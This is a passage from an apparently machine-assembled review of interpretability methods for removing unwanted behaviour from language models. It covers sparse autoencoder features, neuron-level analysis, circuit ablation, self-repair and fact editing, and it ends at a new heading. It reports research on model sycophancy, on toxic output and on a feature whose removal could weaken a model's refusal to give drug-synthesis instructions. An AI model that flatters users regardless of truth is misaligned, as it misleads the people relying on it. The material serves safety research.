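They examined a few features more closely. One fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose, so it seems to represent errors in code rather than misspellings. They suspected that other features represent other kinds of error.

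For each of four other features, Opus rated how well about 1,000 text examples matched the proposed meaning. Strong activations matched it well, but weak ones matched more loosely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the ratings don't describe the dictionary as a whole.

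The ratings show whether a concept is present when its feature fires. Removal also depends on whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, because ablating a feature has no effect on inputs where it does not fire. Templeton and colleagues found this much harder to measure and offered only a basic check, in which the bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

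### Features related to safety in Claude 3 Sonnet

The dictionaries included features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues also found many features related to racism, sexism, hatred and slurs. Openly hateful text activated these features most strongly, while weaker activations sometimes came from text with subtler discrimination. Another feature fired on discussions of gender imbalance in professions, such as a remark that female nurses outnumber male ones. When the team forced features like these to fire strongly, Claude's output changed to match.

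A feature's name is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The gender feature responds to discussions of bias, including objections to it, so removing it could make a model worse at noticing bias. Another feature fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse, so an engineer might well choose to remove it. But it also had the largest estimated influence of any feature on the word "cannot" in Claude's reply to a request for instructions to make methamphetamine, so removing it could weaken the refusal. The team noted that knowing about lies is different from telling them, and said that their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety.

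### Known defects of learned features

The number of features that represent a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary for Claude, two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest, with narrower meanings in the larger dictionaries. Researchers call this feature splitting. An engineer who wanted to remove information about San Francisco from the model would have to find between one and eleven features, depending on the dictionary, and any that the engineer missed would stay in place.

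Feature absorption leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks complete. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word *short*" in two perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1 whenever the word appears. If the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. But "short" always begins with S, so the autoencoder can instead point its "short" feature halfway between the two directions and activate only that feature, at strength √2. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "begins with S" feature that fires on other words beginning with S but not on "short". Ablating that feature would leave the first letter of "short" represented in the model. Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature would not notice the gap.

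The same penalty makes autoencoders underestimate the strength of the features they find, an effect known as shrinkage. If a single feature has true strength t, the autoencoder's estimate is z and the penalty has weight λ, then the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2 (provided t is larger than λ/2). Setting the feature to zero subtracts only z, so λ/2 of the feature's strength remains in the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms sparse autoencoders, and other groups have proposed remedies.

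Reconstruction errors are also more serious than the usual percentages make them look. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstructions, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Even a small increase in loss can matter, because further improvements take more computing power as the loss falls. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult, and that researchers don't know how to evaluate the quality of an autoencoder. An edit that keeps the error term avoids this damage, but the size of the damage indicates how much the dictionary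 misses.

The rarer a concept was in the training text, the less likely it was to have its own feature. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their largest had about 12 million working features, and the other 65 percent of its features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

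A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of broader ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An engineer with only those two features could not remove the city without affecting many others.

Dictionaries can also differ between training runs on the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) for the point that sparse autoencoder features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared training runs of transcoders, which learn sparse features that reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct a single set of activations. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 (roughly 30 percent) had a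 close match in a second run that started from different random weights. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 (roughly 2 percent) did. If a feature for an unwanted behaviour appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to know whether it is a real part of the model or a product of the dictionary's training run.

### Learned features compared with supervised ones

It is hard to measure how much these defects matter for editing because nobody knows a language model's true features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by using a task whose mechanism other researchers had already explained. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work found that some attention heads detect the repeated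 name and its position, and others then copy the remaining name to the output. The relevant facts about each sentence are therefore the repeated name, the other name and the order in which they first appear.

The team used labels for these three properties to build a supervised dictionary. They compared it with sparse autoencoders trained either on sentences of this kind or on general web text.

To test control, the researchers took the model's activation on one sentence and tried to turn it into the activation for another sentence that differed in a single property, such as using a different name in place of Mary. An algorithm chose which features to subtract and which to add, and the features didn't have to make sense to people. The researchers then compared the edited model's output with the output after swapping in the whole activation from the second sentence. They also recorded the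 size of each edit and how many features it changed, because any dictionary would pass the test if the algorithm could replace nearly everything.

The autoencoders learned interpretable features for the task, but these controlled the model less well than the supervised features did. Controlling the model required changing fewer features with autoencoders trained on the task itself than with those trained on general text. When two relevant concepts differed even slightly in magnitude, the task-specific autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger one, a fault that Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. They could also split a property with only two possible values into many features with no clear meaning. The team reproduced both faults in toy models, which suggests that the faults are not peculiar to GPT-2 Small.

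The comparison covers one task in one small model. Supervision also requires someone to know in advance which concepts matter, so it is a poor way to search for behaviours nobody has thought of. But an engineer who already knows what to remove can often produce labelled examples, and may then have little reason to use a sparse autoencoder. Occlusion is a particular concern for removal because the concept that causes a behaviour may have no feature, while a stronger concept beside it has one that looks relevant.

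### The claim that neurons are already clean

For several years, most researchers took the earlier scores as a reason to give up on neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who helped discover the cat-and-car neuron, argued in autumn 2026 that this was a mistake.

His estimate concerns "neuron poles". In most recent language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, because the neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

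aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) uᵢ

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are dot products of the input with two different weight vectors, and σ is a function that stays close to zero when gᵢ is negative. The neuron adds aᵢ times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and each sign counts as a separate pole.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Having one main job is a looser standard than responding to only one concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages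 and to steam engines.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single thing. He describes it as a rough guide, not a precise measurement. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99 to 100 percent of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he made the network smaller, its neurons took on broader meanings, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. He now also thinks that no later neuron uses the car signal that he and Olah found spread across dog neurons. If language models follow the same pattern, removing a neuron would mostly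 damage concepts related to its main function, which would be easier to predict than damage to an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based partly on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. It also reports criticism of the essay from Chris Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the basic problems as hard as before. Hilton says that people in the field understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, since someone might know what every neuron responds to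 without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

Nor has the essay settled the matter among researchers. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described individual neurons as often polysemantic.

### Tests of the claim

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs (the experts) in each layer.

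First, they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. A different set of neurons is weak on each token, so this does not mean that the model could do without 92 percent of its neurons. Next, they traced which components made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

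Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using only a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The team also ablated neurons and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that could in principle be repaired. The first test is fairly easy because random text seldom contains anything close to a neuron's concept. The second is more informative because it measures what the model loses when a description is incomplete.

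All this evidence is strongest for extreme activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions were also most precise in those ranges. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Their sparsity figures came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that part of the work on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have so many more neurons that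 the number needed still rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a full explanation of a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model might have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons.

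inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure depends on what one counts. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has an additional expert that processes every token, which they left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also have not tested Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, which would require someone to label the neurons, but they plan to do that next.

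### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

Further support for neurons as units of analysis comes from learned dictionaries, which were meant to replace them but contain some features that closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They looked for features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. In the late layers of the Gemma models, the share of these "neuron features" in the dictionary ranged from 5.9 percent in the smallest model to 37.1 percent in the largest. Because they fire much more often than other features, they accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all feature activations. Early layers had few of them.

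Neuron features were also far more consistent between training runs. In the transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94 percent of neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with about 9 percent of other features. Much of what was stable in the dictionary was therefore already present in the model's neurons.

Templeton and colleagues found that most of Claude's features had no closely matching neuron, but they studied the residual stream, which carries information from attention heads and many layers of neurons. A transcoder imitates just one MLP layer, so a closer match between its features and that layer's neurons is less surprising.

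Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a simpler replacement for the MLP that used only its most active neurons and a small trained correction. The simpler replacement reproduced the layer's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

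Transcoder features were better than neurons at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. The text contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases. The figure for neurons was close to zero, though it reached 20.1 percent in a newer mixture-of-experts model.

The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Across the full range of activations, the neurons were noticeably harder to interpret and often had several distinct groups of meanings. A typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, which helps reconcile the low scores of 2023 with the high ones of 2026. The weak activations still matter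 to an engineer, because switching off a neuron removes them too.

### A clear meaning and a safe removal

A better description of a neuron does not change the effect of removing it. If 4e:55 really detects a V shape, one could call it monosemantic, and Cammarata would be right that nothing about it is arbitrary. The new description would help an engineer predict the damage to cat and car recognition but would not reduce it.

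Language models pose the same problem. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" to the model's output both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron did not mention John. The neuron has a single, simple meaning when judged by its output, but removing it to make the model forget the password-cracking tool might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

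The choice of test data adds to the uncertainty. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both of Goodfire's publications, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Researchers base a neuron's description on the text they run through the model, so if the neuron has a second role that appears only in rare or unusual prompts, both the description and the test of side effects may miss it.

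Neurons may nevertheless be practical units to edit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that in open-weight models, neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add to the output steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. But successful steering does not show that a behaviour can be removed, because steering can overpower the mechanism behind the behaviour while leaving it in place. An engineer also cannot tell from a description of the John neuron how well the model would answer questions about the Gospels without it, because the description does not show whether other neurons can supply the name.

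## Experiments that locate a circuit and remove it

An engineer has to switch off the neuron that supplies the name "John" and run the model to find out whether other neurons can supply it. Circuit experiments do this on a larger scale. Researchers search for the components that produce a behaviour, remove them, and measure what the model then does. They now find small circuits for some narrow behaviours. Removing components has given less consistent results, partly because other components compensate and partly because the same components serve many tasks.

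### How researchers find a circuit

A search for a circuit starts by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons. An edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first can affect the input of the second. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, almost every node has an edge to every later one.

Researchers then need pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used singular and plural sentence openings from Marks and colleagues. Some are harder than "The teacher" and "The teachers". For example, "The athlete that the manager" must be followed by "likes", and "The athlete that the managers" by "like". Their measure m is again the model's preference for the correct verb, calculated here as a difference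 in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

Activation patching means giving one component the activation it had on the other input and measuring how m changes. Each component needs its own run, which is impractical for single neurons. The models that Michael Li and Subramani studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

The gradient shortcut described earlier, which multiplies the slope of m by the change in each activation, can be very inaccurate when the slope varies. Suppose m equals an activation a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. If a is 2 on the first input and 0 on the second, patching lowers m from 1 to 0. But the slope at a = 2 is zero, so the shortcut estimates no effect. A method called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for half of the distance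 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the difference of 2 gives the correct effect size of 1.

Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes for this. They got better results with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same values on the given input.

The last step is to choose a threshold. Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons and varied the number. In their main tests, Li and Subramani kept the top 10 percent of components for each example and defined the task's circuit as those kept in at least half of 1,000 examples. The model has no built-in boundary around the circuit, so a different threshold would give a different circuit.

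Patching can also mislead when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. For example, a layer might have two activations, p and q. On one input p is 0 and on the other it is 1, but no later component reads it. q affects the output but is 0 on both inputs. Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the second input into the first changes (p, q) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because q has changed, even though the model never used q to tell the two inputs apart.

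### Sufficient and necessary components

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two directions of patching, called noising and denoising. Noising puts an activation from an input without the behaviour into a run that has it, which tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse, which tests whether one activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

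*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, uses logic gates to illustrate the difference. With two components, A and B, the possible results are:

| How A and B combine | Disrupt A alone (noising) | Restore A alone (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | Behaviour continues | Behaviour returns |
| Both are needed (AND) | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stays absent |

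In the OR case, denoising would identify A as important, but removing A would change nothing because B can produce the behaviour by itself. An engineer would have to remove both to stop the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues score a whole circuit in both ways. Let m(M) be the score of the full model and m(∅) its score when every component has its average value. Let m(C) be the score when only the circuit still works, and m(C̄) the score when everything except the circuit works. Then

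faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Completeness matters more for removal. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the model without the circuit 1, completeness is 0.25, so a quarter of the behaviour remains.

Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices they must make, including the size of the components, the replacement value and the token positions. Two teams that choose differently can therefore reach different conclusions about the same circuit.

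### Cutting 12 connections in GPT-2

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau searched directly for connections that a behaviour needs. They wanted to stop GPT-2 Small from continuing toxic text with more toxic text. They represented the model as 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, and looked for a few edges to cut. A cut can be much smaller than a circuit, because the circuit runs from input to output and the cut only has to cross it.

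They gave each edge a weight w between 0 and 1. If v is the output of the sending component and μ its replacement value, the receiving component gets

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

All the weights started at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusted them to minimise

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × size of the cut

The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from the web. The toxic text came from comments on the politics board of the forum 4chan that an automated classifier had rated above 0.9 for toxicity. The team raised λ during training, so the search first found cuts that worked and then dropped the unnecessary ones. Finally, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

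When they used zero as the replacement value, the search cut 12 edges, or about 0.1 percent of the total. With average values, it cut 84. They compared both results with a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to do well on ordinary text and badly on toxic text:

| Model | Toxicity of continuations | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
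|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts barely worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, but they lowered toxicity by only 28 percent. Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxicity and did not worsen predictions when ordinary text appeared alone. When ordinary text followed toxic text, however, the fine-tuned model's predictions were much worse than the original model's.

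The cuts had a larger effect on prompts that the original model had continued with very toxic text, where average toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The cuts may not have caused all of that drop, because the team selected these prompts for their extreme scores. If the model chose its words partly at random, the unedited model's output would probably have scored lower on a second run too.

The cuts also failed by the team's own definition of removal, which requires the edited model to predict the unwanted text badly. The edited models wrote toxic text less often but predicted it about as well as before. Their loss on it hardly changed with 12 cuts and fell slightly with 84.

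In a smaller experiment, Li, Davies and Nadeau used 30 examples to make an image classifier forget the handwritten digit 3. Cutting 400 of its roughly 38,000 connections reduced its accuracy on new images of 3s to 21 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Its accuracy on other digits fell from 99 to 97 percent. They argue that cutting suits small sets of examples because it can only remove information. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so the model may memorise the examples it should get wrong.

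### Circuits of about 100 neurons

A graph of whole heads and MLP layers is coarse, since one MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues traced the choice of verb to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 of them. They found circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores for both faithfulness and completeness. (They counted a neuron separately at each token position.)

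Earlier work had found much larger circuits of neurons, which was one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two technical choices. Previous studies measured an MLP layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders. Neuron circuits also have no reconstruction error in which part of the behaviour could remain.

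The results were similar on a task with an intermediate step, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering them changed the answer.

Verb agreement is a favourable case for removal because the sentences follow a few templates and one word is clearly right. Matched pairs are much harder to write for a behaviour like manipulation. The team therefore also searched without the second sentence of each pair, comparing each activation with zero instead, and reached the same conclusions. But a good completeness score shows only that the model has lost its preference for the right verb, not how well it would do anything else without those neurons.

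### Retraining a small part of a model to reduce sycophancy

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They located the units most associated with sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and retrained only those units instead of ablating them.

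First, they ran existing sparse autoencoders on sycophantic and neutral answers and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They used the autoencoders' decoders to convert the classifier's weights into a score for each unit, and selected the highest-scoring units, about 3 percent of the total. Finally, they fine-tuned the weights attached to those units on neutral answers to leading questions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They call these units neurons, but each is one coordinate of the vector that enters or leaves an MLP layer, whereas Arora and colleagues traced the neurons inside the layer.

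In three sets of questions, the models chose between a sycophantic answer and a neutral one. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic choices:

| Topic | 2B model, before | 2B model, after | 9B model, before | 9B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91 | 50 | 99 | 83 |
| Philosophy | 90 | 50 | 99 | 61 |
| Politics | 50 | 80 | 74 | 86 |

In both models, the edit reduced sycophancy on two topics and increased it on the third, politics, although the paper's discussion lists politics among the improvements. The scores of 50 percent are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would get the same result.

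On other tests, both models became less likely to mirror the user's opinions but more likely to accept delusional statements. The autoencoders didn't clearly help. When the team instead selected units with a classifier trained on the raw activations, the edit worked better on several tests in the larger model and worse in the smaller one.

O'Brien and colleagues report no test of general ability, so their results don't show what else the retraining changed. They warn that it is easy to train a few neurons too much, which can make a model forget other things.

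### Whether a circuit belongs to one task

Li and Subramani tested how well circuits separate one task from another in five models. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences with the right name, questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. They measured each circuit's specificity and its consistency, meaning whether the same components recur across examples of the task.

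They measured consistency as the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. The specificity gap is the accuracy that a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without the circuit of one of the other five. The ranges below cover two ways of scoring components, integrated gradients and RelP:

| Unit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
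|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 78 to 89 percent | 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points |
| Neurons | 4 to 5 percent | 27 to 29 percentage points |

With the larger units, removing a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task little more than removing another task's circuit did. Much of the overlap between circuits came from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Addition was the clearest exception. Ablating the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy at addition, but only 25 percent of its accuracy at the other tasks.

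Circuits made of neurons were more specific, but very few neurons recurred across examples. Ablating those few still considerably reduced performance on most tasks, though it had no effect on the name task. Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders in one model and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Arora and colleagues' small circuits imply high consistency, but this may come from their templates, which vary little except in the nouns and the verb. Science questions vary much more, and each may need different facts. An unwanted behaviour that appears in many kinds of conversation is probably more like the science questions.

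The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. For the larger units, Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.23 for two methods on the same task, and 0.56 for two different tasks under integrated gradients. The components an engineer removes as "the circuit" for a behaviour therefore depend heavily on the scoring method.

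Li and Subramani suggest that some of the sharing may be desirable, because a model that reuses general operations can apply them to new problems. Even if they are right, the shared components would be no safer to remove. They add that their results apply less directly to edits that change one direction in the activations rather than remove whole components.

### Self-repair

Sometimes an ablation changes too little. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They first measured each layer's direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit of the model's top answer when every other layer stays the same. Ablating a layer should lower the logit by at least this amount, since the ablation may also disrupt later layers that use that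 layer's output.

In most layers, the logit fell by less. When the team ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it by less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Other researchers had suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backups, but this model was trained without dropout.

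Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several families of models and on general text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and occasionally exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head.

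They identified two causes of self-repair. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and everything else comes out slightly larger. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the divisor falls by 2 percent, the logit rises by about 0.3. By a rough estimate, LayerNorm accounts for up to 30 percent of self-repair.

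The other cause is neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. An engineer can't easily list such neurons and remove them too, because they differ between prompts. In the case that Rushing and Nanda examined, no single neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensating neurons for more than 16 percent of tokens.

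Partial cancellation also happens without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. When the team hid a layer's contribution from the next layer, that layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, partly replacing it. GPT-2 doesn't show this cancellation, so the 12 cuts that reduced its toxicity might work less well in a newer model.

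Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can work despite self-repair. A search only has to identify which components belong to the circuit, and a few matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance would seldom exclude them. Components near the threshold may still be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of ablation, which puts the model in states that never occurred in training. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during the test.

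This advice is more useful for understanding a circuit than for removing one. An edited model runs with LayerNorm working normally, so any compensation affects what its users see. For removal, it makes more sense to search for the cut with compensation active, as Li, Davies and Nadeau did. They ran the whole partly cut model at every training step, so the loss included the response of later layers.

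Another option is to remove whatever triggers the backups. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first suitable head does the task and clears the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head does the task. The attention heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small, and their backups, fit this description. Removing the signal might then stop both the original heads and their backups. Not every task works this way, since heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

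### Locating a fact and editing it

An engineer who knows where a model stores something may still not know where to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two locations in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. To locate a fact, they used a form of denoising called Causal Tracing. This method adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

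They also edited the model one layer at a time with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact's location were a good guide to where to edit, edits would work best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. Over 652 facts, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, where engineers normally apply ROME, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

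These figures warrant caution because ROME's average success was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Across these versions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero, so the problem is not limited to denoising.

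The researchers tentatively suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, and that a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only short English statements of fact, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and acknowledge that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

Overriding a fact is a poor substitute for deleting it, because the original may still be in the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that location does matter, but that Causal Tracing identifies the wrong components. Because it measures effects on the output, it tends to pick out the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, rather than the MLP layers that first retrieve it. To find those layers for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations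 after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only those layers. The models also gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions, and did so over 40 percentage points more often than after edits to other parts. After edits guided by Causal Tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. Further training also undid those edits more easily.

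The two results are compatible because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the same prompt or a close paraphrase, whereas Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer could still be recovered in other ways. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by Causal Tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

Editing the retrieval layers gave little advantage when the team changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, as most methods did about equally well. Finding the right layers also depended on earlier research into how language models recall facts, and the classifiers worked only because there were just three possible sports. For more varied facts, the team had to trace which MLP layers supplied the components that produce the answer. An engineer trying to remove sycophancy would have no similar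 account of how the model produces it.

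## Experiments on reducing social bias by editing internal features

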